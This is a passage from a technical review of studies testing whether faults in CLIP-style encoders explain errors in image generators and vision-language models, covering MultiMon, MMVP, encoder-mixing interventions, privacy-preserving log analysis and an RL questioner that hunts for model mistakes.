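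By this rule, 80% of the MultiMon pairs were failures, compared with 20.5% of the baseline pairs. With 100 pairs in each group, the difference of 59.5 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain why these generators failed more often on MultiMon's captions than on the baseline's.

A pair counts as a failure if at least one of its images is wrong, because the argument about erroneous agreement predicts at least one mistake but not which caption it will affect. This can make the failure rate higher than the share of wrong images a user would see. If 80% of pairs fail, between 40% and 80% of images are wrong, depending on how often both images in a failing pair are wrong. The rule also turns a low rate of random errors into a sizeable failure rate. A generator that gets 11% of images wrong at random would fail on about 21% of pairs (1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21), which is almost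 exactly the baseline's result.

The baseline's pairs were also easier to label. Their two captions may describe quite different scenes, so even a poor picture of a woman painting is easy to match to the right one. MultiMon's captions are similar by design, so an annotator might reasonably think that a picture fits both "a curious cat" and "a scared cat", but the options didn't include "both". An annotator who guessed between the two captions for each image would get at least one wrong 75% of the time, and the pair would then count as a failure.

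The 9% of pairs labelled visually identical are the clearest example of this problem, but they are too few to change the result much. Even if all of them had counted as failures, removing them would leave 71 failures in every 91 pairs, or 78%. Pairs that differ only slightly could have a larger effect, which nobody has measured. A fairer baseline would use pairs that are just as similar in wording but that CLIP separates well.

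Two authors labelled the images themselves, a weakness that blinding only partly removes. Somebody who has read MultiMon's output for months would probably recognise "A gazelle hunting a lion" as one of its captions, and deciding that a picture matches neither caption also takes some judgement. The paper pools the two authors' labels, which is how 100 pairs can yield 20.5%, and doesn't report how often they agreed. Bias alone seems unlikely to have produced a gap of almost 60 points, but outside annotators could have settled the question fairly cheaply, since there were only 400 images.

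The study is also stronger evidence for MultiMon as a whole than for any particular description. If the 100 pairs were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have about seven, and the study tested each image generator on only about 25 pairs. These samples are too small to show whether negation causes more wrong pictures than spatial relations, or whether Midjourney did better than Stable Diffusion.

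### Comparing descriptions with human guesses

The baseline shows that searching for confused captions helps. Nobody ran human-written descriptions through the same test, so we don't know whether MultiMon's are better. Human-written descriptions would be a strong comparison, because people had already identified several of the failures on the list, including negation and word order.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, carried out a test of human descriptions for a model that detects objects in photographs. They used Domino and a similar program to form groups of photographs with many errors. Fifteen people looked at 40 of these groups, and also at baseline groups of randomly chosen errors, and wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. The team then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured

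$$\text{gap}=(\text{accuracy on typical photographs of the object})-(\text{accuracy on matching photographs}).$$

If a model detected 70% of typical stop signs but 33% of stop signs in snow, the gap would be 37 points. A description counted as correct if its gap exceeded a set minimum, such as 20 points.

People wrote correct descriptions more often for the programs' groups than for the random errors, though far from always. Different people often described the same group differently. A description that fit more of the photographs in its group was not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, most photographs in a group may show snow even though the model does no worse on snow than on anything else. This is a good reason to test descriptions on new inputs, as MultiMon does, rather than trust them because they fit the examples.

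Unlike MultiMon's success rate, the gap also subtracts the model's ordinary error rate. For quantifiers, the gap would be the success rate of pairs that swap "few" for "many" minus that of pairs that swap another single word, such as "red" for "blue". To include people in the comparison, a team could give one group of testers the 150 confused pairs and another group no examples, then ask both groups to describe failures. GPT-4 could write 82 pairs from each description, human or automated, and outside annotators could check that the captions in each pair differ in meaning.

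## Whether encoder faults explain errors in the finished system

MultiMon and the search for CLIP-blind pairs both measure an encoder, but people use the image generator or question-answering model built on top of it. Predicting the product's errors from the encoder's faults takes a further argument:

1. The encoder gives two different inputs nearly the same embedding.
2. Every later component receives only the encoder's output.
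3. So the finished system can't tell the inputs apart, and it gets at least one of them wrong.

This would be sound if the two embeddings were identical, but a later component can amplify a small difference. Let *f* stand for everything that happens after the encoder. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|,$$

where *L* is the largest factor by which *f* can stretch a distance. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.995 are 0.1 apart. If *L* is 1, the outputs are at most 0.1 apart, but if *L* is 50, they can be as much as 5 apart. Training can make *L* large wherever stretching a small difference reduces the model's errors.

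Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989 even though their entries run in opposite order. A component that subtracts 11 from every entry gets (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

The second step also has a gap, because the encoder outputs more than the embedding that the searches compare. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches (576 in the 336-pixel version) and computes an embedding for each patch as well as a summary embedding for the whole picture. The searches compare the summary embeddings, but the answering model LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch embeddings, much as an image generator's cross-attention receives an embedding for each word of the prompt. Two summary embeddings can therefore be similar even when the later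 component receives clearly different inputs.

### Failures in image, video and 3D generators

The main evidence that text-encoder faults cause errors in the finished system is the study in which image generators failed on 80% of MultiMon's caption pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's. The failure rate also rose with CLIP similarity, as expected if encoder faults cause the errors. But captions with similar embeddings usually have similar wording, so the same trend would appear if generators had trouble drawing small differences.

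Tong and colleagues found errors in other kinds of generators too. Shap-E, which makes 3D objects from text, put eight chairs around a table instead of four. VideoFusion, which makes short videos, showed a spinning turbine for "a wind turbine at rest". They ran both captions of a pair and picked out one wrong result, so these examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

The paper concludes that image generators "cannot overcome the failures of CLIP embeddings", but many of its examples have another possible explanation. With the prompt "a kitchen without refrigerator", the encoder may have lost the word "without". Alternatively, the generator may have received a usable embedding and drawn a refrigerator anyway, because nearly every kitchen in its training images had one. The same two explanations are possible for the paper's prompts about an empty glass, a woman proposing to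 a man and a cat chasing a dog.

### The same prompts on generators with other encoders

These prompts also often fail on generators that don't use CLIP's text encoder, which suggests that the encoder isn't the only cause of the failures. Tong and colleagues gave 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper to DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and to DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. They judged the pictures by hand and reported failures on 70.8% of the prompts for DeepFloyd and 69.3% for DALL-E 3.

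Neither percentage is possible with 27 prompts and one verdict each, since 19 failures would be 70.4% and 18 would be 66.7%. Seventeen failures out of 24 would give 70.8%, and 18 out of 26 would give 69.2%, so the team may have left some prompts out. The appendix lists all 27 but gives no counts. If the team used about 24 prompts, the standard error is 9 points, and the true failure rate for such prompts could be from about 50% to 90%.

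The choice of prompts matters more than this arithmetic. The prompts in the figures had already produced a wrong picture on some system, and the paper reports no results for ordinary prompts on DeepFloyd or DALL-E 3 for comparison. For some prompts, such as "a slightly tall building" or "a plane flying below the sky", it's also hard to say which pictures would be wrong.

Still, a failure rate near 70% without CLIP weakens the claim that CLIP's embeddings cause these errors. Tong and colleagues take it as a sign of gaps in encoders' training data. That is plausible for CLIP, whose training captions seldom mention what a photograph lacks. It's less convincing for T5, which learned from ordinary text, where "without" and "not" are common. The generators' training images may matter more here, because all these systems learned from pictures in which kitchens have refrigerators and men propose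 to women.

An experiment could test whether a generator fails because of the encoder or because the scenes are unusual. It would include equally unusual scenes that the encoder clearly distinguishes from their usual versions. If the generator draws these correctly and fails only when the two versions have nearly identical embeddings, the encoder is the more likely cause.

### What the search finds when it runs on T5

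When Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on T5, the eight failures it found had an average success rate of 77.3%. This rate can't be compared directly with CLIP's, because the team set the threshold of 0.88 using pictures from generators that rely, or probably rely, on CLIP. They note that the right threshold depends on the model.

The paper lists two failures as unique to T5, confusing times of day and confusing pronouns. For example, T5 gives nearly the same embedding to a sentence about "he" and one about "they", although the number of people in the picture should change. There may be more failures unique to T5, because GPT-4 also reported that T5 treats "If I had a horse" like "I have a horse", and nothing on CLIP's list matches that. However, CLIP may also have failures that aren't on its list, since the list came from only 150 pairs per corpus.

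DeepFloyd generated incorrect images for prompts such as "they are changing tires" and "a playground full of kids in the evening". The paper also shows prompts specific to T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, on which DeepFloyd failed but Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, did not.

This contrast is better evidence about causes than the shared failures are. A scene that is rare in photographs would be hard for both generators, while an error that appears only in the system whose encoder has the matching fault points to the encoder. However, the evidence consists of a few examples that the team selected, and DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL differ in much more than their encoders. A proper test would run a hundred prompts from each T5-specific and each CLIP-specific failure on both generators. If the encoders cause the errors, DeepFloyd should do worse on the T5 prompts and Stable Diffusion XL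 should do worse on the CLIP prompts.

All of these generators date from 2023, so none of the rates describes a current product.

### Patterns that are hard for both CLIP and answering models

For models that answer questions about images, the first evidence was a correlation between their scores and CLIP's. *Eyes Wide Shut?* sorted the MMVP questions into its nine visual patterns and compared each model's score on each pattern with CLIP's. The Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder.

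A correlation over nine patterns is imprecise. For an observed correlation of exactly 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93. Each of CLIP's nine scores also comes from only 15 pairs of images.

The main difficulty is that some patterns may be harder for any system, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve this. Small text, for example, is difficult to read whichever encoder a model has. The two benchmarks also share many photographs, so a blurry picture could lower both scores. The correlation would be better evidence that encoder faults explain the errors if answering models without a CLIP-style encoder had different strengths and weaknesses.

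### One encoder, very different results

Li and colleagues kept the encoder the same and varied what came after it. They used What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs in which two household objects stay the same and only their positions change, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP has to choose the right caption for each photograph, and LLaVA-1.5 has to answer a question about it. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, which its developers left unchanged in training. The developers of Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V, two other models that answer questions about images, also left the image encoder unchanged.

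The table gives the share of pairs for which a model got both photographs right. Guessing would score 25%.

| Positions | Average CLIP similarity | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Phi-3-V | LLaMA-3-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 80.6% |
| On or under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| Left or right, second set | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.1% |
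| In front or behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

The first row is a counterexample to the argument. The summary embeddings are about as close as a search is likely to find, and CLIP almost always picks the same caption for both photographs, yet LLaVA-1.5 is nearly perfect. Similarity doesn't predict difficulty for LLaVA-1.5 in the other rows either, since its worst result is on the second most similar set. In the last row, one answering model gets nearly every pair right and another does worse than guessing.

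The answering models' scores show what they can extract under good conditions, because all three were sensitive to the wording of the question and Li and colleagues used wordings that worked well. For instance, LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on "on or under" questions when the prompt ended with "Answer on or under". That is a fault in how the model handles language, but a user would experience it as a visual error.

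By changing one thing at a time, Li and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why CLIP fails where LLaVA-1.5 succeeds. They fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's own training data, which includes about 13,000 examples that mention left or right. They also used captions with "left" and "right" swapped as additional wrong answers, and replaced CLIP's text encoder with one derived from the language model LLaMA 2. CLIP's accuracy on single photographs stayed close to 50%. They didn't train CLIP from scratch or with larger batches, so a different training run might still succeed.

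A revised version of the study traced the difference to the patch embeddings. When Li and colleagues trained a copy of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary embedding, it scored about as well as guessing. The summary embedding therefore lacks usable information about left and right, and the search correctly flags this, but it is a mistake to assume that the rest of the encoder's output lacks that information too.

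CLIP's image embedding keeps some details. Koishigarina and colleagues drew cluttered scenes of, for example, green spheres and red cubes, and some scenes also contained one odd object, such as a red sphere. Every scene contained red objects and spheres, so only the combination of color and shape distinguished the odd object. A linear classifier that received only the embedding detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each kind of detail whether a fault in the embedding matters.

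Li and colleagues also found that an embedding keeps different details depending on the question. They converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces a single embedding from an image and an instruction. The converted model passed 30.0% of the MMVP pairs when the instruction included the question, but 9.3% when the instruction only told it to represent the image. CLIP always works in the second way because it embeds the image without the question.

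The finished system can also make errors where its encoder does not, and a search for encoder faults would miss them. Li and colleagues report that answering models did worse than CLIP on one benchmark of edited images. They cite earlier work that attributes such cases to the many rare concepts that CLIP learned from web data but that the answering models have seen too seldom to connect with words.

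### What similarity between two images measures

The objection that CLIP's training never compares two texts also applies to images, and some researchers have argued that this makes image-to-image similarities partly arbitrary. For example, if embeddings had only two dimensions, an image with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the text "cat" could be 60° to either side of that text. Two such images could therefore point in the same direction or be 120° apart.

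*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* replies that training involves many texts. In the example, a second text at a right angle to the first would have a similarity of 0.87 to one possible position of the image and −0.87 to the other, which determines where the image is. In general, if an embedding has n numbers, its similarities to n independent texts determine it completely. A very high similarity between two photographs therefore means that CLIP gives both nearly the same score for any caption, and is not an accident of training.

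That supports the first step of the argument, but the paper's experiments also weaken the link between similarity and missing detail. On a set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP's average precision was 87.1% when searching by image and 99.3% when searching by text. The lower score for image search is not specific to CLIP, since DINOv2, which trained only on images, scored 81.8% on the same search. With 16 labelled photographs of each animal, a classifier using CLIP's embeddings was 99.7% accurate, so the embeddings did contain the information needed to tell cats from dogs. Overall similarity mixes that information with pose, background and everything else that two photographs may share.

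The result also depends on which differences the similarity measure counts. Measuring similarity only along directions that separate object names raised the average precision of a large CLIP model over 13 datasets from 53.7% to 61.3%. On driving photographs, the same change made the model worse at finding scenes with the same weather or time of day.

CLIP-blind pairs may therefore have high CLIP similarity and low DINOv2 similarity partly because the two encoders emphasise different things. The paper didn't test question answering, and it says its experiments don't strictly disprove the hypothesis.

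### Changing the encoder, or changing how the model uses it

Interventions give better evidence about causes than correlations do. If a faulty encoder produces the errors, a better encoder in the same system should reduce them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tried this with LLaVA by mixing DINOv2's image features into CLIP's in different proportions and retraining the model for each mixture. It measured MMVP scores and, on a separate benchmark, how well the model followed instructions.

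| Share of DINOv2 features | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The MMVP score more than tripled at 75%, but the model became worse at following instructions. A second design avoided that decline by giving the language model both sets of features side by side instead of adding them together. It raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, with an instruction-following score of 82.8. This design doubled the amount of image input, but a version of LLaVA with even more input from CLIP alone scored only 6.0%, so the extra input doesn't explain the gain.

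These results show that the encoder affects the answers. They are weaker evidence that the model now detects the differences, because guessing scores 25% and every mixture scored below that. LLaVA usually repeated its answer, so anything that made its answers vary more, even at random, would have moved the score towards 25%. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, the side-by-side design raised the score from 24.7% to 28.0%. That is five more pairs out of 150, and the score is still within the range expected from guessing.

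Li and colleagues tested the opposite intervention, leaving the encoder alone and changing how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words. At each step, the method, called M3ID, computes the log-probability of every possible next word twice, once with the image (*l*₁) and once without it (*l*₀). If the model isn't already confident, the method replaces *l*₁ with

$$l_1+(e^{\lambda t}-1)(l_1-l_0),$$

where *t* counts the words so far and λ was 0.15. The correction favours words that the image makes more likely, and it gets stronger as the answer gets longer.

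Suppose that at the fifth word, "right" has a log-probability of −0.9 with the image and −0.7 without it, and "left" has −1.0 with the image and −1.5 without it. The model would normally write "right". The weight is *e*^0.75 − 1 ≈ 1.12, which changes the scores to about −1.12 for "right" and −0.44 for "left", so the model writes "left".

This raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score from 25.3% to 31.3%. Li and colleagues list the same 31.3% for DIVA, a method that retrains CLIP's image encoder using feedback from an image generator. A gain of nine image pairs is too small to rank the two methods, but the first achieved it without changing the encoder, so the encoder can't be responsible for all of the errors.

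A second test gives a rough idea of how much information goes unused. For each photograph, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the model leaned towards the first answer. A pair passed if the lean was stronger for the photograph where that answer was correct, even if the model would have given the same answer for both. LLaVA-1.5 passed 73.3% of pairs by this rule and CLIP passed 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. If LLaVA-1.5 leaned the right way on a share *d* of the pairs because it had detected the difference, and leaned at random on the rest, then

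$$d+\tfrac12(1-d)=0.733,$$

so *d* is about 0.47. The relevant detail affected the model's output in nearly half of the pairs, but it passed only a quarter under the normal rule. For the other half, the encoder may have lost the detail or the language model may have ignored it completely, and this test can't distinguish the two.

GPT-5's much higher MMVP score doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI hasn't said which image encoder the model uses. GPT-5 may have a better encoder or make better use of a similar one.

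### Many products with one encoder

When an encoder causes errors, it can cause the same ones in every product that contains it. Tong and colleagues connect this with *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many systems fail on the same cases because they share a method or training data. If two products each fail on 20% of prompts independently, both fail on 4% of them. If all the failures come from a shared component, both fail on the same 20%, and switching products doesn't help a user avoid them.

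The published rates don't show where real products fall between these extremes. The study with the 80% failure rate tried each caption pair on only one generator, so it can't show any overlap. The transfer test gave the same prompts to two systems, but the paper reports only a total for each, not the lists of failed prompts needed to calculate the overlap. With failure rates of 70.8% and 69.3%, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 would both fail on about 49% of the prompts if their errors were independent and on 69% if they overlapped completely.

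Automatic checks can have the same problem. Developers often use CLIP to score how well a generated picture fits its prompt. If CLIP barely distinguishes "a few books" from "many books", it may give a high score to a picture of a full shelf when the prompt asked for a few books.

Replacing a faulty encoder is difficult because the generator has learned to interpret the old embeddings. Tong and colleagues point out that most of the models that depend on the encoder would need retraining, and recommend testing widely reused components more rigorously before release. The results from LLaVA-1.5 suggest that a simpler repair is sometimes possible, since a developer can keep the encoder if its full output still contains the missing detail.

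To check whether the encoder is at fault, a developer could train a small classifier on all the word or patch embeddings, instead of the summary embedding, and test it on new examples. If the classifier can distinguish "few" from "many", the information is available and the later components need fixing. If it can't, the encoder is more likely at fault, although a more powerful classifier might still succeed.

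## Choosing what to search: public captions, one application, users' own inputs

An encoder's fault affects only people who write prompts that trigger it, and a search will miss it if the corpus contains no examples. Tong and colleagues found the numerical failure only with SNLI and the temporal failure only with MS-COCO. Searching only SNLI would therefore have missed the temporal failure, which had one of the highest success rates on GPT-4's list.

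SNLI may still contain pairs that differ in time but ranked too low to be among the 150 that the categorizer read. Tong and colleagues suggest using highly diverse corpora or several at once. It's probably better to search each corpus separately and combine the descriptions, as they did, because in a merged corpus MS-COCO's two million flagged pairs could easily crowd SNLI's out of the top 150.

Neither corpus closely resembles what people type into an image generator. A photo caption describes what is in the picture, while someone writing a prompt may ask for a drawing style, name a fictional character or list things to leave out.

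### Aiming the search at self-driving

An evaluator who cares about only one application can focus MultiMon on it in two ways. One is to filter the pairs before the categorizer reads them. Tong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the difference between the two captions in a pair was important for self-driving cars, and used only the pairs for which it answered yes. GPT-4 then described five failures. The table shows their success rates and the share of new pairs that GPT-3.5 judged relevant to self-driving.

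| Failure | Example of the difference | Success rate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A car is stopping or not stopping | 100% | 100% |
| Time | A car is turning left or will turn left | 100% | 100% |
| Degree | A car is moving slowly or very slowly | 96.3% | 100% |
| Position | A car follows a truck closely or at a safe distance | 100% | 100% |
| Attributes of objects | A pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing | 41.0% | 92.3% |
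| **Average** | | **87.5%** | **98.5%** |

The other way is to keep the 14 original descriptions and ask the generator for examples relevant to self-driving. GPT-4 wrote pairs such as "Autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "Autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign". The average success rate was 74.6%, and 95.0% of the pairs were relevant. The same descriptions averaged about 71% without the extra instruction, so restricting the topic didn't make the failures harder to reproduce.

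This approach also works for topics that the corpus can't contain. The game *Pokémon Go* came out after both corpora, yet GPT-4's pairs about it averaged a 66.9% success rate and 82.5% relevance. These are separate averages, and an irrelevant pair can still count as a success. The rates for the individual categories imply that between 53% and 63% of the pairs were both successful and relevant.

Filtering the corpus for captions about one application can reveal failures specific to that application, but only if the corpus has enough of those captions. Instructing the generator to focus on the application works for any topic it can write about, but mostly produces new examples of known failures, using that topic's vocabulary. For example, if CLIP confused the names of two Pokémon, GPT-4 would test for that only by luck, because none of the 14 descriptions covers it.

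GPT-3.5 supplied all the relevance figures, so they should be read with some caution. In the filtered search, it both chose the original pairs and judged the new ones, so the 98.5% partly measures how consistent its judgments are. Tong and colleagues write that the pairs they read were consistently about self-driving, but GPT-3.5 might also rate many ordinary pairs as relevant. Using it to judge pairs written without the instruction would show how often this happens.

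A confused caption about traffic doesn't show that a driving system would make a mistake, because a self-driving car works from cameras and other sensors, not captions. The errors that Tong and colleagues show are in generated media: an image with a car in the wrong lane, a 3D stop sign that should have been a yield sign, and a video of a car running a red light. These errors could matter to a company that generates artificial scenes to train or test its driving software. To find errors in the driving itself, a tester would have to run road footage through the car's own system and check what the car does.

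### Searching what users typed

Tong and colleagues argue that MultiMon helps defenders more than attackers, partly because companies that host image generators can search their users' real queries, while attackers have to rely on public corpora. Searching real queries would also avoid the problem of captions that don't resemble prompts.

The companies' advantage isn't complete, because some user inputs are public. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, includes many requests for help with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They also found that people used the chatbots in WildChat quite differently from Claude, the assistant made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, so public logs from one product are an imperfect substitute for another product's own logs.

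A limited search found no published case of a company mining its users' logs for systematic failures of an image-text product, though companies may well do this without publishing it. The closest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). OpenAI gave more than a thousand people early access to GPT-4V and sampled their traffic from July and August 2023 to learn how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. The aim was to understand these known kinds of risky request, not to discover unknown patterns of wrong answers.

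OpenAI also learned about errors from users of Be My AI, a tool that describes photographs to blind people. One tester reported that the tool had confidently named an item that wasn't on the menu. Such reports come from real use, but they include only the errors that users notice, and someone who can't see the photograph will miss many.

Other developers search data that already has answers. The small model in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which runs on users' devices, answered every question in its training pool, and its developers collected the mistakes. This is easier than searching logs because the right answers are known, but again the pool may not resemble what users ask.

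Some systems produce logs in which the failures are obvious, such as a robot hitting a wall. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) starts with recordings of such failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests a cause for each failure based on selected frames, and another language model groups the causes into named types. For an indoor robot, the types included collisions with thin objects and featureless walls. The team collected 40,000 more training examples in places with these hazards, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of examples from throughout the building reduced it only to 34%.

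The method can't be applied directly to an image generator's logs, because they don't record which pictures are wrong. Even for driving, Gupta and colleagues had to use 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses, because no company had published failure logs from self-driving cars.

### What privacy protection hides

User logs contain personal information, and the methods that protect it also remove some of what a search for failures needs. Anthropic's Clio is designed to find patterns in conversations without having people read them:

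1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries by their embeddings, and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A language model names and describes each remaining group, after comparing its summaries with similar ones outside the group.
4. A language model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

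In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues don't claim a formal privacy guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this kind of system.

Clio's published analyses cover only text, though Tamkin and colleagues mention "special handling" for multimodal information. Clio would also be difficult to apply to an image generator's prompts, because its summaries keep the topic but drop details. "A shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" could both become "the user asked for a picture of a bookshelf", which removes the difference that MultiMon looks for. Short summaries of photographs would lose even more, since they would rarely mention details such as which way a dog was facing.

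Dropping small groups also hides rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find a pattern that occurs only once or prove that a pattern is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. A company could do the same to look for rare failures, but its users would have less privacy.

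Apple uses a method with a mathematical guarantee of privacy to study prompts for Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple explains that it polls the devices of users who have opted in to check whether a particular fragment has appeared in a prompt. Each device sometimes answers at random, so no single answer reveals much about the device's owner.

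A simplified version shows why this works for common phrases and fails for rare ones. Suppose each device answers truthfully half the time and otherwise says yes or no at random. If a share *f* of devices has seen the phrase, the expected share of yes answers is

$$y=\tfrac12 f+\tfrac14,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=2y-\tfrac12.$$

If 26% of devices answer yes, the phrase has appeared on an estimated 2% of them. With 100,000 devices, the random answers give this estimate a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a phrase on 2% of devices is easy to detect, but one on 0.02% can't be distinguished from the noise. Apple sets its noise level so that a term can be discovered only if hundreds of people use it.

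Apple's work on Genmoji, an image generator, is a published case of analysing inputs to an image-text product. Apple collects prompt text and learns which prompts are popular, but not which pictures are wrong. It uses the results to choose realistic prompts for evaluating its models, and those prompts could also serve as a corpus for MultiMon.

### How often a failure happens and how much it matters

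A search can show that a failure exists without showing how often users encounter it. MultiMon selects the most similar pairs, so if 30 of the 150 pairs involved negation, it wouldn't follow that negation causes a fifth of all errors. The success rate doesn't measure frequency either, because GPT-4 writes every pair to fit the description. The frequency of a failure depends on two numbers:

$$\text{frequency}=(\text{share of prompts with the feature})\times(\text{error rate on those prompts}).$$

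Suppose 1% of prompts contain a negation and the generator gets 60% of them wrong, while 10% contain a number and it gets 20% of those wrong. Negation errors then affect 0.6% of all pictures and number errors affect 2%, even though the generator is much worse at negation.

A company could estimate the frequency by drawing a random sample of prompts from its logs and having people compare each picture with its prompt. If 24 of 1,000 pictures had the wrong number of objects, the estimate would be 2.4%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A 0.3% error rate would still mean 75 errors a day for Be My AI, whose testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023.

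For rarer features, a language model could screen a larger random sample of prompts. Suppose it finds negation in 1,500 of 100,000 prompts, and people who check 200 of the resulting pictures find 90 wrong. Prompts with negation that produce wrong pictures then make up about 1.5% × 45%, or 0.7%, of all prompts. People should also check some of the prompts the language model didn't flag, because any negations it missed would make this estimate too low.

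The company also has to decide whether to sample individual pictures or whole conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled Claude's replies, which gives long conversations more weight, and sometimes whole conversations, which weights them equally. The choice matters if people retry after a bad picture. Someone who asks five times for a room without chairs and gets chairs each time adds five failures to a count of pictures but one to a count of conversations.

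Raw counts of failures can be badly wrong. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), people checked 100 failures that a program had collected by comparing a model's answers with stored ones. Only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 cases the stored answer was wrong, and the other 18 were ambiguous. User logs have no stored answers, so they avoid this particular problem, but a language model that judges pictures would make its own mistakes.

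Looking only at failures can also hide damage from a repair. In the same work, retraining a model on collected failures fixed 88.9% of held-out negation failures, but accuracy on negation questions not selected for difficulty fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. Testing on a random sample of user inputs could reveal this kind of decline, which testing on past failures would miss because they include few questions the model used to get right.

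Even an accurate measure of how often an error occurs doesn't show how much harm it does. A user who gets a picture with too many books has to try again, while a missed allergen on a food label could put a blind user in hospital. Be My Eyes, the organisation behind Be My AI, therefore warns users not to rely on it for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. Logs record what a user asked and what the system answered, but seldom what happened next, so a company would have to ask its users how an error had affected them.

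## Generating new tests instead of searching a corpus

A search can return only inputs that already exist. If no picture in the corpus shows a stem-and-leaf plot, for example, the search can't reveal that a model misreads such plots. Other methods write new tests, run them on the system, and use its answers to choose what to try next. MultiMon's generator also writes new captions, but it doesn't use the system's answers to them to choose what to write next.

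Writing new tests brings back the problem of missing labels. A new question about a photograph has no stored answer, so a judge has to decide whether the question makes sense and whether the system answered it wrongly.

### A questioner that trains on the target's mistakes

Jain, Yang and colleagues, in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, use three generative vision-language models:

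- The **questioner** receives a photograph and writes questions about it.
- The **target** is the model under test, and it answers the questions.
- The **verifier** judges the questions and the answers.

In the main experiment, the questioner and the target both start as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The verifier is a newer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It accepts a question as valid if the question is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has an unambiguous answer.

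Training changes only the questioner. For each photograph, it writes several alternative replies, and each reply earns a reward *R*. The training program compares each reply with the others in its group:

$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If four replies receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their values of *A* are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. This is reinforcement learning, because the questioner learns from rewards instead of examples of good questions.

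The reward for a question is

$$R=\lambda_1\,(d_{\text{meaning}}+d_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_2\,(1-V),$$

where *V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and the two λs are fixed weights. An invalid question therefore costs λ₂, and a valid question that the target answers correctly earns nothing. A valid question that the target gets wrong earns a reward that depends on how new the question is:

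- *d*<sub>meaning</sub> is 1 minus the question's highest cosine similarity to any earlier question about the same photograph that the target got wrong.
- *d*<sub>wording</sub> is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of earlier questions about any photograph that begin with the same two words.

Suppose a question makes the target miscount the cups on a table. If its similarity to an earlier successful question about glasses is 0.8, and 49 earlier questions began with "How many", the two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The first question to begin with "Which cup", with a similarity of only 0.4 to earlier ones, would get 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, over seven times as much. The wording term can also reward trivial variety, because "Which cup" and "Which plate" count as different openings.

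### From questions to named skills

The questioner produces thousands of separate questions, so Jain and colleagues use language models to organise them in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads each valid question with its photograph and lists the basic skills needed to answer it.
2. A program pools these skills from all the methods being compared, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by their embeddings. A language model names each group.
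3. The program merges names that mean almost the same thing and assigns the resulting skills to the original questions.
4. A language model sorts the skills into broader families, such as spatial reasoning.

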